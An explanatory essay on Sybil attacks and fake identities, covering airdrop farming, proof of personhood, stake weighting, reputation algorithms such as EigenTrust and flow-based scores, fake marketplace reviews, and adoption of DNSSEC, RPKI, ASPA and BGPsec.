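By May 2024, almost 6 million addresses had used LayerZero, which passes messages between blockchains. The company's announcement, *Addressing Sybil Activity* (Mitch, 2024), offered farmers 15% of their planned tokens if they reported themselves within two weeks. Farmers caught after that would get nothing, and whoever exposed them would receive 10% of their planned tokens.

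Qureshi's *LayerZero Labs Identifies 800,000 Potential Sybil Addresses in Public List* reports that the company first flagged more than 2 million addresses, then tightened its criteria to avoid accusing honest users. This removed over a million addresses from the list, which suggests how uncertain such detection is. According to The Block's *LayerZero's ZRO token faces mixed reactions as sybil crackdown continues* (2024), 1.28 million addresses qualified for the token. Daily messages fell from 348,000 the day before LayerZero recorded who was eligible to a low of 31,000 in mid-June. The Block attributes the fall to departing farmers, but traffic returned to about 300,000 around the token's launch, so the fall is a poor measure of how many users were fake.

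LayerZero's definition of a Sybil also covered people who sent one cent back and forth between blockchains or used popular farming apps. Someone with a single address could do either. The company wanted to exclude users it expected to leave, and its definition combined that judgement about conduct with the question of how many addresses had the same owner.

In other giveaways, the organisers or outside researchers identified these farmed accounts:

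- Optimism first judged 248,699 wallets eligible, then removed more than 17,000 of them, or about 7%, as the crypto news site The Defiant reported. They would have received over 14 million tokens.
- Messias, Yaish and Livshits (2023), in *Airdrops*, describe a farmer who used over 20,000 accounts and a fake token exchange to qualify for ZKsync's giveaway.
- *Detecting Sybil Addresses in Blockchain Airdrops* (2025) uses a set of 193,701 addresses from a Binance event, of which 23,240 carry the label Sybil. The label means that the owner did not appeal or lost the appeal, so it may include honest people who never bothered.

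Messias and colleagues also found that recipients often sold their tokens immediately, including 65.75% of those Lido gave away. This is limited evidence of false identities, because Lido's giveaway had only 516 claims in their data and real people may also prefer cash.

Shared funding can mislead investigators too. *ZAPs* (2026), which tests a scoring system for blockchain rewards, excluded 39 large funders from a scan of 500 wallets because they were exchanges and similar services that send money to many unrelated people. Of the 32 suspected families of wallets that remained, nine passed the paper's validation test. In a separate test, the system's defences reduced a simulated Sybil operator's score by 30%, so the operator kept most of its reward.

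### Making identities expensive

A defence against false identities has to tie each identity to something an attacker can't easily multiply. An authority can do this by checking each applicant, for example against a company register, and issuing it one identity. This assumes that the authority is honest and can tell applicants apart. Douceur's results are the best argument for this approach, but the authority can still be deceived, just as forged papers deceived the multinational carrier in the LACNIC hijack.

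Tor uses a weaker form of admission. Its directory authorities accept at most two relays per internet address and can expel a relay by majority vote, but they don't verify who the operators are. The authorities stopped 4,615 relays in one cloud within hours, but took years to stop KAX17. Winter and colleagues argue that identity checks would drive away volunteers who value their privacy and slow the network's growth. Tor does ask people who run several relays to declare them as a family, so that clients never use two of them in one circuit. This keeps honest operators from accidentally handling the same circuit twice, but it doesn't stop attackers, who don't declare their relays.

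A network can limit fake identities without an authority by making each identity solve puzzles or perform a resource-intensive service. This assumes that attackers do not have vastly more resources than honest participants. Winter and colleagues note that Tor has such a barrier built in, since running 100 relays takes the bandwidth and processing power of 100 relays. Most of the malicious groups they found had fewer than a few hundred members, while Mr. 50 could run up to 290,000 BitTorrent nodes that did almost no work. The two networks differ in other ways, but the gap is about what one would expect from the difference in the work each identity must do. The main failure of this defence is that honest participants must do the work too, and a puzzle hard enough to trouble a data centre would exclude every phone.

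A network can also require a stake, which is a deposit that the owner loses for misconduct. Money locked behind one name can't support another at the same time, so a deposit avoids the weakness in Hop's rule. But an attacker who expects to get the deposit back gives up only the interest on it. A thousand identities at $100 each tie up $100,000, which at 5% interest a year costs about $400 a month. The deposit deters an attacker only if someone can prove misconduct and enforce the penalty, and three carriers that secretly have one owner may never do anything that can be proved to be misconduct. Staking has its best record in blockchains, where software can automatically detect certain offences, such as signing two conflicting versions of the ledger.

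### Friends as evidence

Other defences rely on social links. An attacker can create any number of false identities and link them to each other, but persuading real people to link to them takes effort. The false identities should therefore form a region of the network with few links to the honest part. Researchers call those links attack edges.

*SybilGuard* (Yu et al., 2008) turned this idea into a protocol. Each participant randomly pairs every incoming link with an outgoing one and keeps the pairings fixed, so a route that arrives from one friend always leaves towards the same other friend. To decide whether to accept a stranger, a participant checks whether a long route from its own position crosses one from the stranger. If the network is well connected, two honest routes will very probably cross, which is another case of the birthday paradox.

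Routes from the false region must pass through an attack edge to reach honest people. Under the fixed rules, all routes that enter along the same edge follow the same path from there on. A thousand invented people behind one edge therefore share a single path, which limits how many of them an honest participant will accept.

In a network with *n* honest participants, SybilGuard accepts on the order of √*n* log *n* false identities per attack edge, which was about 2,000 in simulations with a million honest participants. Its successor, SybilLimit, uses many shorter routes and lowers this to the order of log *n*, or about 10 in the same simulations. SybilGuard's guarantee no longer holds above roughly 15,000 attack edges, and SybilLimit's above roughly 100,000.

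Both protocols assume that attack edges are scarce and that the honest network is fast-mixing, meaning a short random walk can end up almost anywhere in it. Tests on real networks found problems with both assumptions.

In 2010 researchers compared several of these schemes and found that, despite their different algorithms, they all essentially ranked participants by how closely connected they were to a trusted starting point. This works if honest people form one tightly knit group. But many real networks consist of separate communities, such as towns or professions, with few links between them. An honest person in a distant community then looks much like a false identity, and an attacker who befriends people near the starting point looks honest.

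The assumption about attack edges did not hold on Renren, then one of China's largest social networks. Researchers working with the company's data detected over 100,000 false accounts and studied another 560,000 that Renren had already caught. They reported in 2011 that most of these accounts had no links to other false accounts. The accounts had befriended ordinary users instead, and so blended into the network. A limit of ten false identities per attack edge has no effect when each false identity has many such edges of its own.

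Renren's users accepted strangers fairly freely, so the result may not apply to networks where links are harder to form, such as signed contracts between companies. The protocols also need an existing social network. Winter and colleagues rejected them for Tor because relay operators mostly don't know each other.

### Proof of personhood

Proof of personhood gives each person one credential. A project called World photographs people's irises with a special device and checks whether each pattern matches one already enrolled. Others have proposed gatherings held everywhere at the same hour, where each person present receives one token for the period. Since nobody can attend two gatherings at once, this method meets Douceur's demand for simultaneous tests.

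The best evidence that biometrics can find duplicates on a large scale is Aadhaar, the Indian government's identity system, which has used fingerprints and irises to screen more than a billion enrolments. Aadhaar depends on a central authority, as Douceur would have expected, and an iris-scanning project likewise depends on trust in whoever makes and runs its devices.

The credential shows that a distinct person enrolled, but the system has to assume that the same person is still using it. People can sell or lend their credentials. In 2023, news reports described a black market in China for World credentials that people in poorer countries had registered. An employer could also enrol twenty employees and use all their credentials. The system would correctly count twenty people, even though one party made every decision.

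### Limiting influence instead of numbers

Bitcoin works without a count of the people taking part. Computers compete to solve a puzzle like Douceur's, and the winner adds the next block of transactions to the ledger. A participant's chance of winning is proportional to its share of the total computing power, so splitting a machine's work among a thousand names doesn't change the odds. Adding the names one at a time doesn't help either, because each new block requires new work.

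Proof of stake applies the same principle to deposits. The system picks participants at random, with odds proportional to the money they have locked up. On Ethereum, each validator requires a deposit of at least 32 ether, and large holders openly run thousands of validators.

Making votes proportional to stake removes the advantage of splitting stake among many names. Suppose 900 honest participants have one unit of stake each and an attacker has 100 units, which it can hold under one name or divide among 100. The attacker's share of the votes depends on how the system converts stake into votes.

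| Votes per name | Attacker's share under one name | Attacker's share under 100 names |
|---|---|---|
| One, whatever the stake | 0.1% | 10% |
| Square root of the stake | 1.1% | 10% |
| Equal to the stake | 10% | 10% |

Let *w*(*s*) be the number of votes given to a stake *s*. Splitting a stake across several names never changes its total votes only if *w*(*a* + *b*) = *w*(*a*) + *w*(*b*) for all stakes *a* and *b*. If a larger stake never gets fewer votes, only proportional rules satisfy this condition. A rule that favours small holders, such as the square root, needs another way to tell them from a large holder using many names. Under a proportional rule, an attacker with 10% of the stake gets 10% of the votes even under one name, so it gains nothing by splitting.

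One party can still be dangerous if it controls too much, however many names it uses. A Bitcoin attacker who wants to reverse a payment has to build an alternative chain of blocks that overtakes the honest one. An attacker who has 10% of the computing power and is six blocks behind has a (0.1/0.9)<sup>6</sup> chance of ever catching up, or about one in 530,000. An attacker with more than half the power will eventually succeed. This has happened to smaller currencies. In August 2020, attackers used rented computing power to replace thousands of Ethereum Classic blocks and spend the same coins twice.

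Splitting a stake among false identities can become profitable again if the effect of stake is uneven. *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks* (2025) studies systems in which one deposit backs several services at once. In a model where all services are alike, an attacker gains nothing from false identities. But if two groups of services have very different thresholds, some attackers can divide their stake among several identities to raise the chance that at least one succeeds. The result is a proof about a model and depends on how the services are connected.

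Weighting participants by their resources works for a shared ledger because they need only an outcome that no small party can control. The furniture maker, however, needs independent prices. If three carriers each post a deposit, the furniture maker's purchasing agent can give more weight to the carrier with the largest deposit, but it still can't tell whether one owner set all three prices.

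## Reputation when a new name is cheap

Even if the purchasing agent could establish that its three carriers have three different owners, it still wouldn't know which of them would get the pallets to Lyon. For that it needs their reputations. A reputation is a forecast of a party's behavior based on reports of its past behavior.

Reputation depends on identity, because a report about the carrier Northline is useless if it actually describes another firm. But a carrier can prove its identity and still have a terrible record. An endorsement differs from both identity and reputation. A trade association that recommends Northline lets the carrier benefit from the association's own reputation, though the association may never have shipped anything with Northline.

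### Four attacks on a record

- **Self-praise:** Northline invents twenty customers, who all report punctual deliveries.
- **Slander:** a rival reports that Northline lost pallets it never carried.
- **Whitewashing:** a carrier with a bad record drops its name and registers a new one.
- **Betrayal:** a carrier delivers forty small loads on time, at a profit of 50 euros each, then takes a 30,000-euro deposit for a large one and disappears.

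Friedman, Resnick and Sami (2011) treat whitewashing, careless or dishonest feedback, and phantom feedback from false identities as separate threats, and *A Sybilproof Indirect Reciprocity Mechanism for Peer-to-Peer Networks* (2009) also names slander. Betrayal, in which a carrier earns a good reputation and then cheats, is especially hard for any scoring rule to handle, because every earlier report about the carrier was true when the customer wrote it.

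### What honest newcomers pay

The textbook chapter *Attacks and Defences* calls whitewashing a cost of "cheap pseudonyms", a phrase from Friedman and Resnick's *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). They asked how much cooperation a community can sustain when anyone can change names for free.

In the model, players meet in random pairs each round, and everyone can look up what each name has done before. If both cooperate, each gains 1. A player who cheats a cooperator gains 2, and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. After each round, a fraction α of the players leaves and newcomers replace them.

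When names are permanent, players can punish anyone who cheated in the previous round and cooperate with everyone else, so almost nobody cheats on purpose. If players can get new names for free, a cheater can return in the next round as a newcomer. The community could threaten to stop all cooperation after a single offence, but then one malicious player or one accidental mistake would end cooperation for everyone.

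What remains is to make newcomers pay dues. A newcomer has to cooperate, and the veteran it meets sometimes cheats it anyway. The dues must be just large enough to cancel what a veteran could gain by cheating and changing names. In a large group where mistakes are rare, this means that veterans cheat newcomers with probability

1 / ((1 − α)(2 − α))

If α is 0.1, players stay for ten rounds on average and the probability is 58%. A newcomer can then expect about −0.05 from its first round instead of 1. It later recovers only half of this loss, by cheating newcomers itself.

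Friedman and Resnick prove that when the group is large and mistakes happen, no stable arrangement can raise the average payoff per round substantially above 1 − α/(2 − α), where α is the share of players who leave each round. If everyone cooperated, the payoff would be 1. The loss is therefore 5% if a tenth of the players leave each round, and 14% if a quarter do. Honest newcomers bear much of this loss because nobody can distinguish them from cheats returning under new names.

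Newcomers' dues are milder in practice. On eBay, a seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before sending the goods, and new sellers had to accept lower prices. To measure the price difference, Resnick and several colleagues later had an established eBay seller of vintage postcards sell matched lots under his usual name and under new ones. Buyers paid about 8% more for the lots sold under his usual name, which had a long record.

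A community can also charge an entry fee, but people value money differently. Suppose a fee hurts a wealthy player only a hundredth as much as a poor one. The fee must then exceed 100 units to stop the wealthy player from cheating and paying to re-enter under a new name. A poor player, who can expect to earn only about 10 units in a lifetime, will stay away.

Friedman and Resnick prefer a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. As in the other schemes that limit each person to one identity, someone has to check who each applicant is. Here an intermediary does this, then signs one name per person in each community. It uses a blind signature, so it doesn't see the name it signs. They compare this to signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. Members of a community remain anonymous but can't start again there under a new name.

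The model covers only whitewashing, and it assumes that the published history is accurate and that players can't choose their partners. In a real marketplace, a newcomer can invent customers and trade with them to fake the record it was supposed to earn through its dues.

### EigenTrust and a ring of false peers

An obvious answer to invented customers is to give more weight to reports from those with good reputations. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) did this for file-sharing networks, where malicious users answered searches with decoy files.

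Each peer *i* counts its good downloads from peer *j* and subtracts the bad ones. It replaces negative results with zero, then divides each result by the total, so that it has exactly one unit of trust to distribute. The share that goes to *j* is *c<sub>ij</sub>*. The system then computes every peer's global score *t<sub>i</sub>* in repeated rounds:

new *t<sub>i</sub>* = (1 − *a*)(*c*<sub>1*i*</sub>*t*<sub>1</sub> + *c*<sub>2*i*</sub>*t*<sub>2</sub> + … + *c<sub>ni</sub>t<sub>n</sub>*) + *a p<sub>i</sub>*

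The bracket adds up the trust that others place in *i*, weighted by their own scores. In each round, the last term returns a fraction *a* of all trust to pre-trusted peers, such as the network's founders. *p* is each peer's share of that fraction, and is zero for everyone who isn't pre-trusted.

A small example shows what they contribute. Peers A, B and C are honest, while X, Y and Z are three names of one attacker. A and B each divide their trust equally between the other two honest peers. C has had nine good downloads from A, nine from B and two from X, so it gives X a tenth of its trust. X, Y and Z each divide their trust between the attacker's other two names. All six start with equal scores.

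Without pre-trusted peers (*a* = 0), some trust flows into the ring through C in every round and none leaves. The ring starts with half of the total trust and has 75% after 20 rounds and 98% after 100. The next table shows the settled scores, with *a* = 0.2 in the last two columns.

| Peer | No pre-trusted peers | A pre-trusted | A and X pre-trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 39% | 20% |
| B | 0% | 25% | 12% |
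| C | 0% | 26% | 13% |
| X, Y and Z together | 100% | 10% | 55% |

With A pre-trusted, the attacker could run thirty names instead of three and the ring would still have 10%, because its total depends on how much trust enters through C. But if the founders mistakenly include X among the pre-trusted peers, the ring gets more than half. Kamvar and colleagues stress that no pre-trusted peer may belong to a malicious group, and suggest choosing very few.

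Even with a good choice, X can still raise its score by adding a fake accomplice. If X had no accomplices and rated nobody, its score would be 2.2%. With one fake accomplice, and the two trusting only each other, X's score rises to 5.7%, because the trust that C gave X keeps circulating between the two names.

Kamvar and colleagues simulated a network of 63 good peers, three of them pre-trusted, and added malicious peers until they made up 70% of the total. Bad files stayed at around 10% of downloads, and good peers had shared many of those by mistake. The attackers did not know each other in advance, which made this the mildest of the paper's four threats. In the most elaborate one, some attackers supply only genuine files and use the trust they earn to promote others who supply only bad ones.

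EigenTrust turns negative balances into zeros, so a slanderer can withhold trust from an honest peer but can't push its score below a stranger's. A known cheat also ranks no lower than a newcomer, so it gains nothing by whitewashing. The drawback is that every newcomer starts at zero. In the simulations, peers picked a source with a score of zero 10% of the time, because otherwise a newcomer might never get a chance to prove itself.

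Zhang and colleagues point out that EigenTrust assumes fairly stable identities. They also warn that a single overall score lets a participant earn trust in one line of business and abuse it in another, so their version for AI agents keeps a separate score for each topic. This would stop an agent from using a good record in translation to win freight contracts, but the agent could still earn trust in freight and abuse it there.

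### Why equal treatment fails

In 2005 Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved that the trouble with false identities isn't peculiar to one formula. Their result rests on four premises:

1. The system computes scores from a network of trust, in which a weighted arrow from one participant to another records how much the first trusts the second.
2. A participant can split into any number of names and draw any arrows between them. It can divide the trust that honest participants have given it among those names, but can't create more of it.
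3. The rule is symmetric, which means that a score depends only on the pattern of arrows. If two participants swap places in the network, they swap scores.
4. The rule is non-trivial, meaning that it sometimes gives two participants different scores.

It follows that in some network a participant can use false names to draw level with someone who used to rank above it.

To prove this, suppose Northline ranks first and a fraudster ranks last. The fraudster invents a duplicate of every participant and copies all the arrows between them. This creates two identical networks, and a symmetric rule cannot tell the real Northline from its duplicate. Both get the same score, so the fraudster has a name that ties for first place. A rule that gives everyone the same score would avoid this problem, but it could not rank anyone.

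Loiseau's lecture slides, *Network Economics* (2016), give a stronger version of the theorem, in which an attacker needs only one extra name instead of a copy of the whole network. This version applies to PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages, and EigenTrust without pre-trusted peers is similar to PageRank. The theorem doesn't show how much an attacker gains in a typical network, and a platform can get around it by using information from outside the network, such as a company register.

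The other way out is to drop the third premise. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) notes that Cheng and Friedman also found asymmetric functions that resist false identities. These start from one participant, such as the purchasing agent. A duplicate network gains nothing because no arrow leads to it from the starting point. *MeritRank* (2022) states the requirement for personalised rules of this kind as giving a participant a positive score only if a path connects it to the starting point.

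One such rule ranks others by their shortest chain of trust from the starting point, counting strong trust as a short link. An attacker can't shorten its own chain by adding names. It could break chains that run through it, but anyone at the far end of such a chain already ranked below it.

Pre-trusted peers also break the symmetry, but X still gained from a false friend in the EigenTrust example. A score based only on the network therefore needs a trusted starting point to resist Sybil attacks, but having one is not enough.

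### Following the money

Flow-based scores treat each link as a pipe and measure how much could flow from the buyer to the candidate, so the bottleneck determines the score. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) builds these links from payments that AI agents have already made, which means nobody has to write a review.

Suppose the furniture maker has paid a warehouse 400 euros. A second customer has paid the warehouse and Northline 800 euros each, and a third has paid them 100 euros each. Money can flow from the furniture maker through the warehouse and its other two customers to Northline. Those two customers could carry 900 euros between them, but the furniture maker's payment limits the flow to 400, which is Northline's score.

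Suppose a fraudster invents a thousand customers, each of whom pays the fraudster's own carrier a large sum. The fraudster keeps the money, but the score is zero because none of these customers has ever paid the warehouse. To get a score of 400, they have to pay the warehouse 400 euros. Ramji and colleagues prove that the score can't exceed what the attacker pays to honest providers, however many names the attacker uses.

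The proof assumes that the attacker controls none of the providers the buyer already uses. It also assumes that honest customers have never paid the attacker, so it does not cover betrayal. A carrier that plans to disappear with a deposit will first collect many genuine payments.

Another gap appears when several names compete. Because the system scores each candidate separately, the same 400 euros can raise the scores of twenty of the fraudster's carriers at once. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) describes this weakness of maximum-flow scores in general. An attacker with a score of 5 can create a hundred names that each score 5, and a participant who extends credit to each of them may lose 500.

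Sources disagree about whether maximum flow protects the ranking. Stannat and colleagues think it does, because no false name can outscore its creator. Loiseau says it protects only the score, and a small example supports this. Suppose a buyer trusts V with 5 and W with 1, and V trusts W with 5. W scores 6 and V scores 5. V then splits into two unconnected names, one to receive the buyer's trust and one to pass trust on to W. The first name still scores 5, but W falls to 1, so V's first name now ranks above W.

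Ramji and colleagues used 66 million payments from x402, a payment system for software agents, to test several rules for ranking providers. They looked at 813 buyers who later paid a provider they had never used. For each rule, they measured how often that provider had ranked first and how much an attacker would have to spend to take first place for all 813 buyers.

| Rule | Next provider ranked first | Cost of first place |
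|---|---|---|
| Count all payments to the provider | 3.7% | $217,539 |
| Count buyers who share a provider with this one | 23.2% | $358 |
| Maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 |

The first rule looks expensive to manipulate only because an attacker would need about 12.8 million payments to itself, each with a fee of 1.7 cents, to reach first place. A place in the top ten costs $848. Plain maximum flow is hard to manipulate, but it produced ties for 78% of buyers because a buyer's own small payments are often the bottleneck for many candidates at once. The amplified version increases the capacity of the buyer's links according to how many customers connect the buyer to the candidate. In the warehouse example, this would raise Northline's score from 400 to 800.

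The $8,259 is a fifth of what the 813 buyers had spent in total. An attacker targeting one victim pays much less. For example, the biggest buyer had spent $12,612, and taking first place on its list cost $291.

Personal scores cover fewer cases than a public average. A buyer who has made no payments gets no scores, and a new provider has none until someone connected to the buyer has paid it. The provider a buyer chose next was on the buyer's list of candidates in 70.5% of cases with 15 days of payment history, and in 90.7% with 90 days. These figures describe only an active minority. Of the 136,646 buyers in the 90-day record, 3,656 bought anything in the following month. The test also measures whether a rule predicts whom a buyer will pay, not whether the buyer was satisfied, and many of the pairs in the data traded only once.

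### What marketplaces did about fake reviews

Large marketplaces usually show every visitor the same average rating. A symmetric score like this can't resist false identities by itself, so marketplaces defend it with information and powers from outside the network of ratings. Christiano (2016), in *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, observes that many systems depend on secret algorithms, low stakes or side information about users, and compares this to cryptography before it had a theory.

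The most common protection is to accept feedback only from people who have bought something. In 2014, Dina Mayzlin, Yaniv Dover and Judith Chevalier compared reviews of the same hotels on Expedia, which let only its own customers post, and TripAdvisor, which let anyone post. Small independent hotels, which have the most to gain from fake reviews, had relatively more top ratings on TripAdvisor than on Expedia, and their neighbours had relatively more bad ones. This is indirect evidence that hotels fake praise for themselves and criticism of their competitors, and it suggests that requiring a purchase reduces both.

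Requiring a purchase makes a fake review cost money, but the cost can be low. Some eBay sellers offered near-worthless items for a penny to collect positive feedback, which they could use to sell expensive goods. On Amazon, sellers recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups. The reviewer bought the product at full price and gave it five stars, and the seller refunded the money through PayPal. Amazon's records showed a purchase by a real person, so proof of personhood would not have helped either. Researchers who followed this trade found that ratings fell after sellers stopped buying reviews, as disappointed customers added one-star ratings.

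Honest buyers can also have reasons to keep quiet. Friedman and Resnick mention that eBay's founder had to urge users to leave negative feedback, apparently because they feared getting negative feedback in return. In 2008 eBay stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings. Only an operator that controls the feedback form can make such a change for everyone.

Deposits ran into the problem that the theory predicts for entry fees. In October 2011 Taobao Mall, a Chinese marketplace owned by Alibaba, announced that it would raise sellers' annual fees and increase their deposits from 10,000 yuan to as much as 150,000, to drive out sellers of fakes and shoddy goods. Thousands of small merchants protested. Some placed large numbers of orders with big shops, gave them bad ratings and demanded refunds, so requiring a purchase before a rating did little to stop the slander. Within days Alibaba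 postponed the increases for existing sellers and reduced the deposits. A marketplace operator also has to decide when a seller forfeits the deposit.

Policing fake reviews depends mostly on the platform's operator. Amazon says it blocked more than 250 million suspected fake reviews in 2023, a figure that doesn't show how many got through. Amazon can compare payment cards, delivery addresses and devices across accounts, which outsiders can't see. It has also sued the administrators of more than 10,000 Facebook groups over fake reviews. Buyers and honest sellers can't check most of its decisions.

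A public payment ledger could replace the operator in one of these roles, because it lets anyone verify that a payment took place. It can't show whether the seller later refunded the money in cash, whether the goods arrived, or who should get the deposit if they didn't.

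## Why some defences spread and others stalled

The internet has no operator that can change the rules for everyone at once, as a marketplace operator can for its buyers and sellers. Each domain owner decides whether to sign its records, and each network decides whether to reject false routes. Each pays for its own work, although much of the benefit may go to others.

### When adoption pays

Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, model this as a comparison that each party makes for itself. A party adopts a defence when

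*b*(*s*) > *c*

where *c* is what the defence costs that party and *b*(*s*) is its own benefit when a share *s* of the others take part. If the benefit is below the cost when *s* is near zero, nobody wants to go first, even if everyone would gain by adopting together. The share at which the benefit overtakes the cost is the tipping point, after which adoption spreads without further help.

Suppose an attack costs the carrier Northline 200 euros a year on average, and a perfect defence costs it 50 euros a year. Some defences save Northline the full 200 euros whatever anyone else does. A signature works only when the other side checks it, so Northline saves 200*s* euros if a share *s* of its customers check. Other defences work only if every network along a path takes part. If the path crosses four other networks, and each has independently adopted the defence with probability *s*, Northline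 saves 200*s*<sup>4</sup> euros on average.

| Share taking part | Works alone | Needs the other side to check | Needs four other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | €200 | €0 | €0 |
| 25% | €200 | €50 | €1 |
| 50% | €200 | €100 | €13 |
| 75% | €200 | €150 | €63 |
| 100% | €200 | €200 | €200 |

Signing is worthwhile when more than a quarter of customers check signatures. The path defence is worthwhile only when adoption exceeds 71%, which is unlikely if every network makes the same calculation.

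SSH, a program for logging in to a distant machine over an encrypted connection, is useful to an organisation even if no one else adopts it. A company's staff mostly log in to the company's own servers, so an administrator who installs SSH at both ends gets nearly the whole benefit at once. *Why are some protocols hard to deploy?*, a 2013 post on a cryptography mailing list, says that anyone in charge of a server could be using SSH within minutes, while DNSSEC needed the cooperation of many parties.

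A receiver that checks signatures and rejects everything unsigned loses contact with honest parties who haven't adopted signing yet. But if it accepts unsigned messages, a forger can leave the signature off. Ozment and Schechter argue that the receiver needs a secure way to find out who signs. DNSSEC provides one through the parent zone, and the RPKI through ROAs. This makes it much easier to start checking, but leaves everyone who hasn't signed unprotected.

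### Adoption in figures

DNSSEC and the RPKI each need some parties to publish data and others to check it, so a single adoption figure can mislead. According to APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026), DNSSEC validation, in which users' resolvers check signatures, reached 36% in 2025. Secure delegation, which requires a domain to have a signed zone and a DS record in the parent zone, reached 7% that year.

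Address holders have moved much faster. IPinfo's *RPKI Now Protects 70% of Internet Routes* (October 2026) reports that ROAs covered 70% of routes, up from 54% a year earlier and about 67% in July.

Measuring how many networks reject invalid routes is harder, because a network may be safe only because its provider has already removed them. *A path forward* (Clark, Testart and colleagues, 2023) cites measurements from December 2021 to September 2023 in which 12.3% of the tested networks behaved as if they, or all their transit providers, consistently enforced route origin validation (ROV). Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* adds that 36.2% did no validation, which leaves about half with partial protection.

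*RoVista+*, by Chung, describes a newer measurement that distinguishes networks that check routes themselves from those protected by a provider. Researchers announced a prefix of their own and gave selected networks a ROA that made the announcement invalid. If a network could no longer reach the prefix, something was filtering the route. If several networks lost contact at the same moment, a shared provider was probably doing the filtering. In one case, 94 networks behind the American carrier Comcast lost contact together. Of the 21,827 networks measured, 2,942 (13.5%) were protected, but only 1,127 of those did their own checking.

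APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) gives a higher figure of 26.6% for February 2026. It uses a different method that tests from many users' connections, so a large consumer network counts for more than a small office network. The figure varies by region, from 61.3% in ARIN's region to 13.2% in APNIC's.

ASPA records, the signed lists of a network's providers, are spreading from a very low base. APNIC (2026) counted 87 networks with a record at the end of 2024 and 556 a year later. Zhang (2026), in *Seventy AS 0 ASPA objects, and the networks behind them*, counted 4,136 on 16 November 2026, about 5% of all networks. These counts don't show how many networks check other networks' records. Much of the growth came after RIPE NCC made the records easy to publish in 2025 and ARIN's service became fully available in January 2026.

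| Defence | Publishing | Checking |
|---|---|---|
| DNSSEC | 7% of domains (2025) | 36% of users (2025) |
| ROAs and ROV | 70% of routes (October 2026) | 13.5% of networks protected, 5.2% by their own checks (February 2026) |
| ASPA | About 5% of networks (November 2026) | Unknown |
| BGPsec | Essentially none | Essentially none |

DNSSEC validation is more widespread than signing because a few large resolver operators can turn on validation for hundreds of millions of users, while signing depends on the owners and hosts of hundreds of millions of domains. In the RPKI, signing is ahead of validation. A large carrier can cover thousands of prefixes with ROAs in one project, but each network has to decide for itself whether to start rejecting invalid routes.

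### Why almost nobody signs paths

BGPsec, which the IETF published as a standard in 2017, comes closest to the last column of the example. It protects a route only if every network on the path signs it. Clark and colleagues explain that it also needs a key for every router and extra computation at every hop.

Low adoption is only part of the difficulty with signed paths. *BGP Security in Partial Deployment* (Lychev, Goldberg and Schapira, 2013) simulated how much they would help on a 2012 map of 39,056 networks. It assumed that every network already rejected false origins and that a hijacker would falsely claim a direct link to the victim. Even with no signed paths, at least 60% of networks on average kept using a genuine route, mainly because the forged path was one network longer.

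How much signed paths help depends on whether networks choose a signed route over a cheaper unsigned one. In a survey of 100 operators, 10% would put security first, 20% would put it after cost, and 41% would put it after both cost and path length. The rest did not answer. If networks put security third, the most popular choice, the share on a genuine route could not rise above 75% whichever networks adopted signed paths, a gain of at most 15 points. When half of all networks adopted signed paths and put security first, the gain was about 24 points.

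Adoption by the biggest carriers improved security surprisingly little in the simulation. All 13 top-level carriers and their customers at the edge of the network, together a fifth of all networks, used signed paths. If these networks ranked security below cost when choosing routes, destinations with signed paths became less than 0.2 points safer.

In one example, a web host has a direct, signed route to the carrier Level 3 and pays Level 3 for the traffic. A hijacker claims a link to Level 3, and the false route reaches the web host through a peer that carries traffic for free. The web host prefers this route because it is cheaper, even though it is unsigned and four steps long. Lychev and colleagues call this a protocol downgrade attack. Most networks pay a provider to reach the biggest carriers, so those carriers are the hardest to protect with signed routes.

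Adopting signed paths can even expose other networks to false routes. In another simulation, a Polish internet provider chose a genuine route of three steps over a false one of five. Its own provider then adopted signed paths and switched to a longer, signed route. This lengthened the genuine route to six steps, so the Polish provider switched to the false one.

The map is old and the attacks are simulated, so the percentages are a rough guide to today's internet. The underlying reason still applies, because networks prefer routes that cost them less. This preference helps explain why engineers have turned to ASPA, which needs only a published list and a network that checks routes against it and rejects conflicting ones outright.

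### Why addresses got signatures before domains

ROAs and DNSSEC signatures both help their owners only if others check them, yet ROAs cover 70% of routes, while 7% of domains have a complete chain of signatures.

DNSSEC's critics mention the fear of outages most often. In September 2021 the workplace chat service Slack began signing slack.com, ran into errors and withdrew its DS record. Some resolvers had stored the record for up to a day, so they continued to expect signatures that Slack no longer supplied, and their users couldn't reach the service. When more resolvers check signatures, signing a domain protects more users, but a mistake like Slack's also cuts off more of them.

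Mistakes with ROAs can also take a network offline. Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* mentions that North Korea lost its few connections to the internet through an error while setting up a ROA. Kentik (2025) describes how, in January 2024, an attacker used the leaked password "ripeadmin" to log in to Orange España's account at RIPE NCC. The attacker changed the company's RPKI settings so that many of its genuine routes became invalid, and networks that enforce ROV dropped them. Chung found that changes to a ROA take one to two hours to take effect, so correcting one doesn't help immediately. ROA coverage has still continued to rise, so the fear of outages can't be the whole explanation.

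RPKI and DNSSEC differ more in upkeep. ARIN had 8,403 organisations registered for RPKI services in early 2026, though about 15% had never created a ROA. 98% of those registered let ARIN run the system that holds the keys and signs, so they have to edit a ROA only when their routes change. A domain owner who runs DNSSEC has to renew signatures and replace keys. When the key-signing key changes, the owner also has to get a new DS record to the parent zone at the right time, often by pasting it into a registrar's web form.

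CircleID's *DNSSEC Doesn't Need a Better Story* tries to separate two possible reasons for low adoption, the burden of maintaining keys and DNSSEC's poor reputation. It reports DNSSEC use across 905 domains in twelve sectors in August 2026. Governments outside the American signing mandate had the highest rate, at 33.8%, followed by DNS and hosting infrastructure companies at 29.2%. The rate was 20.4% for the largest cloud companies and 2.9% for sports brands. The article concludes that organisations sign their domains when someone has the job of maintaining the keys, whatever their budget or technical skill.

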